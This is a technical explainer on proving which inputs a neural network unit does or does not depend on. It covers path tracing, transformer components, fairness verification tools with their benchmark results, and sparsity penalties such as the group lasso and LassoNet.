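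DAGMA recovered the graph of influences except for one wrong connection, but it overestimated the strength of some influences and underestimated others relative to the coefficients, in no predictable pattern. When Waxman and colleagues used derivative norms instead, with no sparsity penalty, they recovered the whole graph, and their estimates were much closer to the coefficients. A likely explanation for DAGMA's errors in strength is that a sigmoid is almost straight near zero, so a sigmoid network that fits a linear function can shift scale between its layers with almost no effect on its output, much as a ReLU network can.

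This was a single simulated system, chosen because the right answer was easy to see. On nonlinear simulations, the two methods ranked the influences in partly different orders. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders agree completely, was 0.53 on one kind of data and 0.74 on the other. So the weights gave some information about the strength of the influences, but much less than their success in recovering the linear graph would suggest.

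### Tracing paths through layers

A zero column removes an input from the whole network. Often we want to know only whether one unit, several layers up, depends on that input. We can find out by tracing paths. A path is a chain of weights, one from each layer, that leads from an input to a unit. If any weight in the chain is zero, the path is broken. If every path from an input to a unit is broken, the unit does not depend on the input.

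Nobody has to list the paths one by one. Lachapelle, Brouillard and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning*, replace every weight by its absolute value and multiply the layers' matrices together:

C = |W_L| · … · |W₂| · |W₁|

Each entry of C adds up, over all the paths from one input to one unit, the product of the weights along the path. The entry is zero exactly when every path is broken. For example, take the earlier three-unit network and add a fourth unit, v:

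h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₃)

u = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

v = ReLU(h₂)

The product of the two matrices is

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| v | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The unit v depends on neither x₁ nor x₂, although both have nonzero first-layer weights.

The absolute values are essential. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, which depends on x, but its two paths have products of 1 and −1, which would sum to zero without the absolute values.

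Path products also solve the rescaling problem, because rescaling a unit leaves the product along every path unchanged. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) uses paths for this reason. Path products do not solve the cancellation problem. In the four-unit network, the entry of C is 4 for the irrelevant input x₂ and 2 for x₁, so x₂ still looks stronger. Path tracing can list too many inputs, but it never leaves out one that matters as long as the zeros are exact.

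The 2019 method also handles entries that are tiny but not zero. Whenever the summed entries for an input fall below 0.0001, the program permanently disconnects that input, so the remaining network is exactly independent of it. Disconnecting the input may still change the function noticeably, because a small path product guarantees a small effect only when the nonlinearities do not amplify and the inputs are not too large.

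A network's designer can also choose the zeros before training. Germain and colleagues multiply each weight matrix by a mask of zeros and ones. The product of the masks counts the unbroken paths from each input to each output. If the count is zero, the output cannot depend on that input, whatever values the other weights take. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Neural Networks for Density Estimation and Causal Inference*, start with a table of which outputs may depend on which inputs, then compute masks whose product is zero wherever dependence is not allowed. This approach cannot discover dependencies, so it suits someone who already knows them.

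The path test becomes less informative with depth. With a fan-in of f, a unit L layers up can depend on as many as f^L inputs, and a simple network reaches the earlier figure of 1,024 for a fan-in of 2 and ten layers. Suppose a network has 1,024 nonnegative inputs and each unit computes ReLU(a + b) from its own pair of units or inputs below. The first layer has 512 units, the second 256, and so on up to a single unit in the tenth layer, whose value is the sum of all the inputs. The network uses 2,046 of the 699,050 possible weights between consecutive layers. The top unit therefore depends on all 1,024 inputs even though more than 99.7% of the possible weights are zero and each unit is easy to understand.

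A unit depends on fewer original inputs when the units feeding into it draw on the same few inputs. To keep that number small, a penalty has to favour patterns of zero weights that create this overlap.

### Residual connections, normalisation and attention

The networks described so far pass numbers from each layer only to the next. Transformers, the networks behind language models, have three parts that make it harder to trace which inputs a unit depends on.

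A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. In a transformer, the running total is called the residual stream, and each of its entries is a channel. The connection gives every channel an extra path around the layer, with a weight of 1. A column of zeros in one layer's weights therefore stops that layer from using the channel, but a later layer may still use it. Residual connections can also make dependence spread faster. Suppose one neuron with a fan-in of 2 adds to each channel at each layer. A channel's new value can then depend on three old values, its own and two others. After ten layers it can depend on up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, if the stream has that many channels.

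The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues have another shortcut, a direct path from the latest token (a word or word fragment) to the output. When the model predicts the next token, a full table of token pairs adds a score for each candidate based only on the latest token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which. The table is simple to understand, but zeros elsewhere in the model don't remove the path it creates.

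Normalisation rescales the whole stream before each layer uses it. RMSNorm, the version Gao and colleagues chose, divides every channel by the root mean square of all the channels. If four channels have values 3, 4, 0 and 0, their root mean square is 2.5, so the first channel becomes 1.2. If the second channel drops from 4 to 0, the root mean square falls to 1.5 and the first channel becomes 2. Strictly speaking, then, a neuron with a nonzero weight only on the first channel still depends on every channel.

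Setting one channel to zero often changes the others only slightly. Most of the models had 2,048 channels. If a model's channels are all about equally large, the change is roughly 0.02%, which a modest tolerance would cover. Zeroing a channel much larger than the rest would have a bigger effect, so the channel sizes have to be checked for each model.

Gao and colleagues chose RMSNorm over the more common LayerNorm so that zero would keep a special meaning. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the channels. In the example with 3, 4, 0 and 0, it would turn each zero into about −0.98, so the next layer would receive a nonzero value from an inactive channel. Activation sparsity adds another dependence that the weights do not show. At many points, their models keep only the largest quarter of the values, so whether one value is kept depends on how large the others are.

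Attention is the part of the model that moves information between positions in the text. At each position, an attention head computes a query and compares it with a key from every position up to that point. The comparisons determine each position's share, and the shares add up to one. The head's output is the average of the positions' values, weighted by those shares. Queries, keys and values each have their own weight matrix, so a head ignores a channel entirely only if that channel's column is zero in all three.

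Even when an attention head's weights are sparse, the zeros rule out only channels, not positions. The head applies the same matrices at every position, so if it uses a channel, its output at the 200th token can depend on that channel at each of the first 200 tokens. Changing one token's key also changes every other token's share of the attention. The model computes these shares anew for each text, so we have to run it to find out which earlier tokens had a noticeable effect.

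## How can irrelevance be checked or proved?

Path tracing is the check that takes the least computation. It proves that an input is irrelevant to a unit whenever zero weights break every path between them. But it misses cancellations, like the one in the four-unit network that always outputs x₁. To detect those, we have to look at what the network computes.

### Random tests

The simplest way to check whether a unit depends on an input x_k is to run the network on random input values, then run it again with only x_k changed. If the unit's value differs between the two runs, that single pair of inputs is a counterexample to irrelevance and proves that the unit depends on x_k.

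If the value never changes, the conclusion is only statistical. Suppose a share p of all such tests would show a change. The chance that n independent tests all show no change is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is just under 5%. So after 3,000 tests with no change, we can be 95% confident that the share is below about 0.1%. The bound is roughly 3/n, so 30,000 such tests would lower it to 0.01%.

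The bound holds for a network of any size, but only for the distribution that the tests sampled. Take a unit with 20 binary inputs:

u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀ − 19)

Suppose a unit has 20 inputs and outputs 1 if every input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing x₁ then matters only when the other 19 inputs are all 1. If the tests set each input by a fair coin flip, that happens on average once in 524,288 tests, so 3,000 tests have only a 0.6% chance of finding such a case. If each input is instead 1 in 99% of cases, changing x₁ changes the output 83% of the time. Testing with coin flips would therefore give a correct bound on how often x₁ matters for coin-flip inputs, but that bound would be badly misleading for someone using the unit on the second kind of data.

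The testing tool ADF uses gradients to look for counterexamples (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, *DeepGemini*, 2023), which makes them easier to find if they exist. But its tests are not independent random draws, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply when the search finds nothing. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) likewise notes that DICE, which measures discrimination by testing, cannot guarantee that there is none.

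Testing becomes a proof if it covers every combination of inputs. This is easy for the LogicNets neurons with 4,096 possible input combinations, but infeasible for a typical credit-scoring network. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) puts the number of possible applicants in one standard dataset, with 20 attributes per person, at more than 435 trillion.

### Two copies of the network

Formal verification covers whole sets of inputs at once. Most verifiers check properties of a single run of a network, such as whether its output can exceed 5 when the inputs lie in a given box. Checking irrelevance means comparing two runs, so researchers join two identical copies of the network into one larger network. The copies share every input except x_k, which the second copy replaces with its own input, x_k′.

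For the four-unit network, the joined network has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₂′, and two outputs, f(x₁, x₂) and f(x₁, x₂′). A solver looks for values in the domain that make the two outputs differ. If it finds some, they are a counterexample showing that x₂ matters. If it proves that there are none, x₂ is irrelevant. If it runs out of time, we don't know whether x₂ is irrelevant.

Xie and colleagues prove that a network's decision is independent of the chosen inputs if and only if the two copies always agree. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) proves a similar equivalence. It adds that a failed search counts as a proof only if the program has explored every feasible region of the joined network, and otherwise counts only as testing.

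Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, generalise the construction. (A hyperproperty is a property that relates several runs of the same system.) For an input with a few possible values, such as a category, they use one copy of the network per value. They also add two small networks, which they build by hand. One generates the inputs to compare. The other combines the results into a single number that is negative exactly when the property fails. This makes it easy to include a tolerance τ, because the second network can compute

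τ − |f(x) − f(x′)|

Boetius and Leue left experiments to future work, so their paper gives a method but no evidence of what it costs to run.

Ordinary training leaves small nonzero weights on inputs that don't matter, so even these inputs will usually have some effect. It is therefore more useful to check whether an input's effect can ever exceed a small tolerance, such as 0.01, than whether it is exactly zero.

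### Interval bounds and case splitting

To rule out every counterexample, a verifier has to cover infinitely many inputs. The simplest way is to compute a range for each unit, starting from the ranges of the inputs. Here are the ranges for the four-unit network when x₁ is fixed at 0.5 and x₂ can be anything from −1 to 1:

| Unit | Sum before ReLU | Unit's value |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 1.5 |
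| h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) | −1.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| h₃ = ReLU(x₂) | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| h₄ = ReLU(−x₂) | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The output is h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + h₄. By this calculation, its lowest possible value is 0 − 0.5 − 1 + 0 = −1.5, and its highest is 1.5 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2.5.

The true output is always 0.5. The interval from −1.5 to 2.5 is correct because it contains this value, but it is far too wide to show that x₂ is irrelevant. It is so wide because the method treats the four units as if they could vary independently. The output could reach 2.5 only if x₂ were 1 (making h₁ 1.5) and −1 (making h₄ 1) at the same time.

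Splitting into cases solves this. Once we know whether the sum inside a ReLU is positive or negative, the ReLU is just a linear formula:

| Range of x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 − x₂ | 0 | −x₂ | 0.5 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0.5 + x₂ | 0 | 0 | −x₂ | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 + x₂ | 0 | x₂ | 0 | 0.5 |

In every case x₂ cancels and leaves exactly 0.5. If x₁ can vary too, the signs of x₂ and x₁ + x₂ give four cases, and the output is x₁ in all of them.

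The splitting works only because we kept the formulas. If we had kept only the ranges, in the last case h₁ would run from 0.5 to 1.5 and h₃ from 0 to 1, so we could conclude only that the output lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Cutting x₂ into narrower pieces would shrink that interval but never reduce it to a point. Many verifiers therefore carry formulas in terms of the inputs from layer to layer, and compute numbers from them only when necessary.

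Another improvement is to bound the difference between the two copies directly. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, track the difference between each neuron and its twin in the other copy. To see why this helps, take

f = 100 · ReLU(x₁) + 0.01 · ReLU(x₂)

with both inputs between 0 and 1. Each copy's output can be anything from 0 to 100.01, so bounding the copies separately allows a difference of 100.01. But the copies share x₁, so the difference in the first term is zero, and changing x₂ can change the output by at most 0.01. If x_k has no path to a neuron, the difference there is zero as well, so this method also proves everything that path tracing proves.

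### What the fairness verifiers have settled

Much of the practical work on this problem comes from research on discrimination. Suppose a network decides who gets a loan. Researchers want to prove that its decision never changes when a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age, changes and everything else about the applicant stays the same. This property, called dependency fairness, causal fairness or individual fairness, means that the decision has no functional dependence on the attribute over the whole box of possible applicants. A network with this property can still treat groups unequally. Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019) note in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* that a network that never receives an applicant's race can still use the ZIP code as a substitute.

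Their tool, Libra, cuts the input space into boxes until, in each box, only a limited number of ReLUs could still be either on or off. It then works backwards from the possible decisions to find which inputs lead to each, handling many boxes in parallel. These are its best results on networks that predict income from US census data:

| Hidden neurons | Share of input space settled | Time |
|---|---|---|
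| 20 | 99.9% | 1 h 29 min |
| 80 | 61.4% | 10 h 25 min |
| 320 | 24.3% | 9 h 42 min |
| 1,280 | No result | Over 13 h |

Libra settles an input when it finishes analyzing it, whether it finds the decision fair or biased. The results were much better when Urban and colleagues asked about a narrow group of people, which made up 0.009% of the input space. Libra then settled over 99.9% of the group's inputs even for the largest network, in as little as seven minutes.

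In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) used the two-copy construction with a general-purpose constraint solver and tested it on 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons. The solver alone settled one network in 30 hours. They made the problem manageable by cutting the input space into small boxes and removing the many neurons that are always off within each box. Cutting the space without removing neurons did not help. With both steps, Fairify settled 19 of the 25 networks in 30 minutes each, and three more when it had an hour and smaller boxes.

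All 22 of these answers were counterexamples. Fairify did not prove any network fair over its whole domain, but it proved one credit-scoring network fair in 199 of 201 boxes. When the solver can't reach an answer, Fairify removes further neurons that stayed off in simulations but might not always be off. Any answer it then finds applies to the reduced network and may not hold for the original. Biswas and Rajan suggest using the reduced network in place of the original.

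Xie and colleagues' tool, DeepGemini, did produce full proofs, but for the narrower question of whether race could affect predictions of reoffending for women under 25. They tested it on ten networks with 120 hidden neurons, trained on data that had been made fair. DeepGemini proved that race couldn't affect the predictions of eight networks and found counterexamples for the other two, taking 213 seconds on average. It also found counterexamples for all ten networks trained on biased data. When the question covered everyone, and the networks had 50 to 250 hidden neurons, it proved an average of 51% of the input space fair in 30 minutes, compared with 27% for Libra.

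FairQuant is much faster than Fairify. It computes bounds for each group separately, and if the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the box along the input that seems to matter most. Kim and colleagues ran it on Fairify's 25 networks and seven others. For one network, Fairify proved nothing in 30 minutes, while FairQuant proved 99.8% of the input space fair in 1.2 seconds. The largest network had 10,000 hidden neurons, and FairQuant classified its whole input space in 101 seconds, 97.6% as fair and 2.4% as unfair. Across the 32 networks, it proved between 19% and 99.8% of the input space fair, and it found counterexamples in every network.

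Another approach is to measure how often the decision changes. In *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022) compute the regions of input space where each group gets a favourable decision and measure where those regions don't overlap. This gives a calculated share instead of the statistical bound that random testing gives. But the method has to go through every combination of categories, and eleven categorical inputs with ten options each have 100 billion combinations.

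More recent work has added tools, but the basic limits remain. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) includes a fairness verifier that reports the share of inputs for which it can prove fairness. It can check whether a prediction stays the same when a protected attribute changes, and whether nearby inputs get similar outcomes. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts training from networks designed to be fair. Fairify proved these starting networks fair over the entire input space for every dataset. The trained networks did well in fairness tests, but a proof about the starting weights does not by itself cover the trained weights.

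The many counterexamples are less discouraging than they look for someone who wants to read off which inputs a unit depends on, because most of these networks took the protected attribute as an ordinary input with no penalty on using it, so a small effect was to be expected. The results show that verifiers can find such effects in networks of a few hundred neurons, and can sometimes prove that there are none in large parts of the input space.

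### An unchanged decision and an unchanged value

Most of these tools check whether the decision changes, which is easier to satisfy than a requirement that the number behind it stays the same. Kim and colleagues illustrate their method with a tiny hiring network. An applicant has an interview score s from 1 to 5, a gender g (0 for female, 1 for male) and e years of experience, from 0 to 5. The network computes

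h₁ = ReLU(2s + 0.5g + 1.2e)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.2s + 0.7g + 0.4e)

output = 0.2h₁ − h₂

and recommends hiring if the output is positive. For an applicant with s = 5 and e = 5, the output is 2.2 for a woman and 1.6 for a man. Both get the job, so a fairness verifier counts this pair as fair. With s = 1 and e = 3, the output is 0.12 for a woman and −0.48 for a man, and the decision changes.

There are only 30 combinations of interview score and experience, so we can check them all. Gender changes the decision in 6 of them and the output in 28. FairQuant proves that gender never affects the decision when the interview score is 4 or 5, because the output's lower bound is then at least 1 for both groups. But gender still changes the output in 11 of the 12 combinations with those scores.

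A hidden unit passes a number to later layers, which may respond to changes in that number even when it stays on the same side of a decision threshold. To show that an input is irrelevant to the unit, we therefore need to prove that the unit's value stays within a tolerance when the input changes. This implies an unchanged decision only if the value is further than the tolerance from the threshold, or if the tolerance is zero.

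Fukuda and colleagues verify limits on how much an output's value can change. Their tool, SABRE, allows all the inputs to differ slightly between the two copies, but one can hold every input except x_k equal. They tried it on 817 problems, using networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons and time limits from seven minutes to two hours. An existing method, RaVeN, settled 115 of the problems, and SABRE settled another 204 by splitting them into cases. The remaining 498, or 61%, were left unsettled.

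Many of these problems also covered only a small part of the input space. For the handwritten-digit networks, each pixel could differ from its value in one particular image by at most 12/256 of the brightness range. A claim about pixel 40 over all possible images would have to cover a much larger region.

### Why the cost grows, and whether sparsity helps

Biswas and Rajan explain that each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider. Making a second copy of the network doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares this maximum.

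Most combinations of on and off ReLUs never occur. The four-unit network has 16 possible combinations, but only three occurred when x₁ was 0.5. Exact verification can take time exponential in the number of undecided ReLUs, the ones that could still be on or off somewhere in the domain. Tumlin and colleagues therefore offer a second mode for large networks, which samples inputs and gives a probabilistic guarantee. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) also describes a trade-off between handling large networks and always reaching an answer.

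Zero weights should make this easier, at least for a single unit. Suppose a second-layer unit has nonzero weights on only four first-layer units. Verifying it involves just those five ReLUs, or ten in two copies. If x_k feeds only one of the four first-layer units, the two copies can share the other three, which leaves seven ReLUs and at most 128 on/off combinations. A unit with nonzero weights on 1,000 first-layer units would involve 1,001 ReLUs before any copying. The advantage shrinks with depth, because a unit in the tenth layer can have 1,022 other ReLUs below it even if every fan-in is 2.

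The experiments support this idea only indirectly. When Fukuda and colleagues let all the inputs vary, an average of 406 out of 2,068 ReLUs were undecided, and SABRE's splitting settled 24 of 45 problems. When they let only an eighth of the inputs vary, 17 ReLUs were undecided and it settled 41. FairQuant also did better with fewer inputs. It settled the whole input space of the 10,000-neuron network, which had six inputs. For a 200-neuron network with 13 inputs, it took longer and proved only 25% of the input space fair. But those two networks were trained on different data, so the number of inputs may not be the only reason for the difference.

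Fairify's success came from removing neurons that were off throughout a box. This is closer to activation sparsity than to weight sparsity, since those neurons could have had any number of nonzero weights. None of these experiments compared dense and weight-sparse versions of the same network, but they suggest that a unit with few effective inputs would take less computation to verify if the weights on its other inputs were exactly zero. The verifier still has to include inputs with small weights.

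## Which penalties make a unit drop inputs?

To remove an input from a network, a penalty has to take all of the input's weights to exactly zero.

Robert Tibshirani's lasso, from 1996, is linear regression with an L1 penalty. Each input has a single weight, so every weight that reaches zero removes an input. Automatic relevance determination, which David MacKay and Radford Neal developed for neural networks in the 1990s, gives each input its own scale that sets how large the weights leaving that input are likely to be. It estimates these scales from the data. If an input doesn't help explain the data, its scale shrinks and so do all its weights.

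### From single weights to whole inputs

As Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues (2016), in *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks*, point out, nothing in a plain L1 penalty favours zeros that fall in the same column. They use the group lasso instead, which penalises the length of each column:

λ · Σ √m · ‖w_k‖

Here w_k is the column of weights leaving input k, m is the number of weights in the column, and ‖w_k‖ is the column's length, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This length is zero only when every weight in the column is zero.

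The group lasso removes more inputs than L1 because its condition for keeping an input's weights at zero is easier to meet. When all of an input's weights are zero, L1 keeps them there only if the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is smaller than λ in magnitude. The group lasso requires only that the root mean square of those slopes be smaller than λ. For example, if λ is 0.2 and an input has four weights with slopes of 0.3, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02, L1 keeps the input because the largest slope exceeds λ. The group lasso drops it because the root mean square is only 0.15.

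The gap grows with the width of the layer. Suppose a layer has 400 units and the slopes for an irrelevant input are independent, normally distributed noise. The largest slope will typically be about three times the root mean square, so L1 needs a λ about three times as high to remove the input, and that λ also penalizes the weights on relevant inputs more heavily. In Scardapane and colleagues' MNIST network, whose first layer also had 400 units, L1 set 91% of the first-layer weights to zero but left an average of 658 of the 784 pixels connected.

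The factor √m matters only when columns have different numbers of weights. First-layer columns all have the same number, so the formulas below omit √m.

### The shrinkage step

Luo and Halabi (2023), in *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization*, train with a procedure that reaches exact zeros. For the group lasso, it repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, leaving out the group penalty.
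2. Move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Multiply each first-layer column by max(0, 1 − t/‖w_k‖), where the threshold t is proportional to λ.

The third step shortens each column by t, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than t. If t = 0.1, the column (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so the step multiplies it by 0.8 and gives (0.24, 0.32). The column (0.03, 0.04) has length 0.05, so it becomes (0, 0).

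Ordinary gradient descent does not stop at zero. If it moves a column of length 0.05 by 0.1 towards zero, the column ends up 0.05 away on the other side, and the next step sends it back. Scardapane and colleagues used ordinary optimisers and set any weight below 0.001 to zero at the end. That gives exact zeros, but the cutoff depends on the scale of the weights.

Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, avoid the overshoot by changing how the network stores its weights. In the simplest version, each column is a product g·v of a trainable number g and a trainable vector v, and the penalty is

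(λ/2) · (g² + ‖v‖²)

The penalty (λ/2)(g² + ‖v‖²) is ordinary weight decay on a number g and a vector v whose product is the column. Many pairs of g and v produce the same column. For the column (0.3, 0.4) with λ = 1, choosing g = 1 and v = (0.3, 0.4) gives a penalty of 0.625. The penalty is smallest when g and the length of v are equal, at about 0.71 each. It is then 0.5, which is the length of the column. Weight decay on the two factors therefore acts as a group lasso on their product. Kolb and colleagues prove that the two training problems have the same local minima. Their method shrinks a column smoothly toward zero, so the program only has to round a tiny remainder to zero.

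### Cancelling weights and the escape route

The group lasso also works on the four-unit network that always outputs x₁ but has nonzero weights on x₂. The network's two weight columns have lengths √2 and 2, so the penalty at λ = 1 is 3.41. Setting x₂'s column to zero leaves the network's function unchanged and lowers the penalty to 1.41.

Training can get from one version to the other in small steps. Multiplying x₂'s column by a number c between 0 and 1 has the same effect as multiplying x₂ itself by c, and the function doesn't depend on x₂. The loss therefore stays the same while the column shrinks, and the penalty falls all the way. The argument works for any network and any irrelevant input, provided the domain is a box that includes zero. At a local minimum of the penalised loss, then, every input that the function doesn't depend on has a column of zeros, and a nonzero column means that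 the function does depend on the input. (L1 and weight decay give the same guarantee. The group lasso is better at removing inputs on which the function depends slightly.)

However, a ReLU network can shrink the penalty without dropping any inputs. Dividing all the first-layer weights of the four-unit network by 100 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 100 leaves the function unchanged but lowers the penalty from 3.41 to 0.034. Removing x₂ then lowers the penalty by only 0.02 instead of 2. A larger factor can make the penalty as small as you like.

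Luo and Halabi close this route with an L2 penalty on all the weights. Zou and Tian (2026), in *GRIP2*, put one on every layer after the first:

loss + λ · Σ ‖w_k‖ + (α/2) · (sum of the squared later weights)

For the network ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) with λ = α = 1, the first-layer penalty is 1.41 and the later penalty is 1. Dividing the first-layer weights by 100 and multiplying the later weights by 100 changes these penalties to 0.014 and 10,000.

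The L2 term also makes column lengths more informative. In the network ReLU(3x₁) + ReLU(x₂), rescaling the units could give either input the longer column. The rescaled version with the lowest total penalty has column lengths of 2.08 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. This order is correct, but the ratio of the lengths is about 2, while x₁'s slope is three times that of x₂ where both units are active.

The fixed limits that Dinh and Ho place on every weight also prevent unlimited rescaling, because the rescaling has to stop when a later weight reaches its limit.

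### Shrinking the relevant inputs less

The group lasso shortens every column by the same amount, including the columns of important inputs. According to Luo and Halabi, the network tends to compensate by keeping unimportant inputs. Raising λ to remove them also weakens the important inputs, which reduces accuracy.

The adaptive group lasso gives each input its own penalty strength. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, describe it in two stages:

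1. Train the network with the group lasso and record the length L_k of each column.
2. Train again with the penalty ζ · Σ ‖w_k‖ / L_k^γ, where ζ sets the overall strength and γ is a positive number.

With γ = 2, the value they used in their experiments, an input whose column had a length of 0.5 gets a multiplier of 4, and one whose column had a length of 0.05 gets a multiplier of 400. The second run therefore penalizes the weaker input 100 times as heavily. *Feature Selection for High-Dimensional Neural Network Potentials with the Adaptive Group Lasso* (2023) applies the same two-run method to networks that model the forces between atoms.

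Concave penalties do something similar in a single run, because their pull fades as a column grows. Luo and Halabi use two of them, SCAD and MCP. Under MCP, the pull on a column of length r is

λ · (1 − r/(aλ)) for r up to aλ, and zero beyond that

where a sets how quickly the pull fades. Here are the results of one shrinkage step with a threshold of 0.1 and a = 3:

| Column before | Group lasso | MCP |
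|---|---|---|
| (0.03, 0.04) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0.12, 0.16) | (0.06, 0.08) | (0.09, 0.12) |
| (0.3, 0.4) | (0.24, 0.32) | (0.3, 0.4) |

Both methods remove the small column, but MCP leaves the large one unchanged. SCAD applies the full pull toward zero to small columns, then reduces that pull to zero as columns get larger.

A simpler concave penalty raises each column's length to a power below 1. Columns of length 0.5 and 0.05 add 0.5 and 0.05 to the group lasso penalty, but they add 0.93 and 0.74 to this one when the power is 0.1. As the power approaches zero, every nonzero column adds nearly 1, so the penalty approaches the number of inputs with nonzero columns. Kolb and colleagues get penalties of this kind by splitting each column into more than two factors.

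Concave penalties also behave differently when two inputs carry the same information. In the earlier example where x₁ always equals x₂, these two functions fit equally well:

| Function | Sum of squares (L2) | Sum of sizes (lasso) | Sum of square roots (concave) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 |

An L2 penalty favours using both x₁ and x₂, the lasso penalizes using one or both equally, and the concave penalty favours using only one. The concave penalty therefore gives a shorter list of inputs, but which of the two it keeps is arbitrary.

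Zou and Tian warn that when inputs are strongly but not perfectly correlated, the penalty strength can determine which one is kept. They therefore vary both the strength and the power during training and average the column lengths. They also give the network a "knockoff" of each input, a synthetic variable with the same pattern of correlations but no further information about the answer. They score each input by how much longer its column is than its knockoff's. If the knockoffs are accurate, this controls the expected share of false selections. The method finds relevant variables but doesn't by itself leave a network with few inputs.

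Concave penalties have more local minima, so the starting point matters. Luo and Halabi start with a small λ and a network that uses all the inputs, then raise λ gradually, initializing each run from the previous result. When they started from a sparse network and lowered λ, the network kept the same few inputs until it jumped to using all of them.

### What Dinh and Ho prove

Selecting inputs by their columns makes sense only if the data determine which columns should be zero. Dinh and Ho's first theorem shows that in a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant units, any other set of weights that computes the same function has the same zero columns. Deeper networks lack this property in general, and so does the four-unit ReLU network.

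Dinh and Ho extended the result to deep networks. They proved that the adaptive group lasso, with the group lasso as its first stage, is selection-consistent. This means that as the number of training examples grows, the probability approaches 1 that every relevant input has a nonzero column and every irrelevant input has a column of exact zeros. The theorem assumes that:

- the right answers come from a network of the same design, plus random noise;
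- the nonlinearities are analytic, a strong form of smoothness that tanh has and ReLU lacks;
- the network stays the same size as the data grow, and its weights stay within fixed limits;
- the inputs have a positive, continuous probability density throughout a bounded region, which rules out exact duplicates;
- both runs find the exact minimum of the penalised loss, and their penalty strengths fall at suitable rates.

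The proof first shows that the group lasso gives suitable multipliers for the second stage. With enough data, the columns of relevant inputs stay above some fixed length, while those of irrelevant inputs shrink towards zero. The multipliers on the relevant inputs therefore stay bounded, and those on the irrelevant inputs grow without limit.

Suppose that an irrelevant input still has a nonzero column of length r after the second stage. Setting this column to zero raises the loss by at most B·r, where the constant B bounds how fast the loss can change with the weights, and lowers the penalty by ζ·r/L_k^γ. With enough data, ζ/L_k^γ exceeds B, so the change lowers the sum of loss and penalty. This contradicts the assumption that training had found the minimum.

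Dinh and Ho proved only that the plain group lasso makes the columns of irrelevant inputs approach zero, which doesn't imply that they ever reach it. They knew of no proof that the method selects the right inputs. In their simulations it never found exactly the right set, but they left open whether it must fail in general.

The assumption about exact minima is the hardest to accept, because training a network usually finds a local minimum at best. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) raises this problem with gradient-based training and proves selection consistency for a method that doesn't rely on such training. Developers also can't use the theorem to choose ζ, because the required rate depends on a property of the network that nobody would normally know. The theorem supports the two-stage design but doesn't guarantee the result of any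 particular training run.

### LassoNet

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, give each input a single weight that controls all its others. Their network adds a direct linear connection, called a skip connection, to an ordinary network g:

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d·x_d + g(x)

Training minimises loss + λ · Σ |θ_k|, subject to a hierarchy constraint that no first-layer weight on input k may exceed M·|θ_k| in size. With M = 10 and θ_k = 0.02, for example, every first-layer weight on input k must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. If θ_k is zero, those weights must all be zero, so the network does not depend on input k at all. At M = 0, only the linear part can use the inputs, so the method becomes the ordinary lasso.

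The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train the full network without the penalty.
2. Raise λ by a small percentage.
3. Take gradient steps, and after each one move every θ_k and its column to the nearest values that satisfy the constraint, allowing for the penalty on θ_k.
4. Record which θ_k are nonzero, and return to step 2 until none are.

Step 3 adjusts an input's direct weight, θ_k, and its first-layer weights together. Suppose M = 1, the threshold is 0.1, θ_k is 0.3 and the first-layer weights are 0.5 and 0.1. The weight of 0.5 breaks the constraint, and the best compromise sets both it and θ_k to 0.35, leaving the weight of 0.1 unchanged. So θ_k rises despite the penalty, because the hidden layer is using the input. The input drops out only if |θ_k| plus M times the sum of the absolute values of its first-layer weights is at most the threshold.

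One pass through the algorithm produces a sequence of networks with fewer and fewer inputs. Lemhadri and colleagues suggest choosing a set of inputs from this sequence and training a new network on those alone to undo the shrinkage. *Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the hierarchy constraint but also trains on slightly altered examples to make the selection more stable. Its network has several outputs, so each input has a vector of direct weights, and the norm of that vector replaces |θ_k|.

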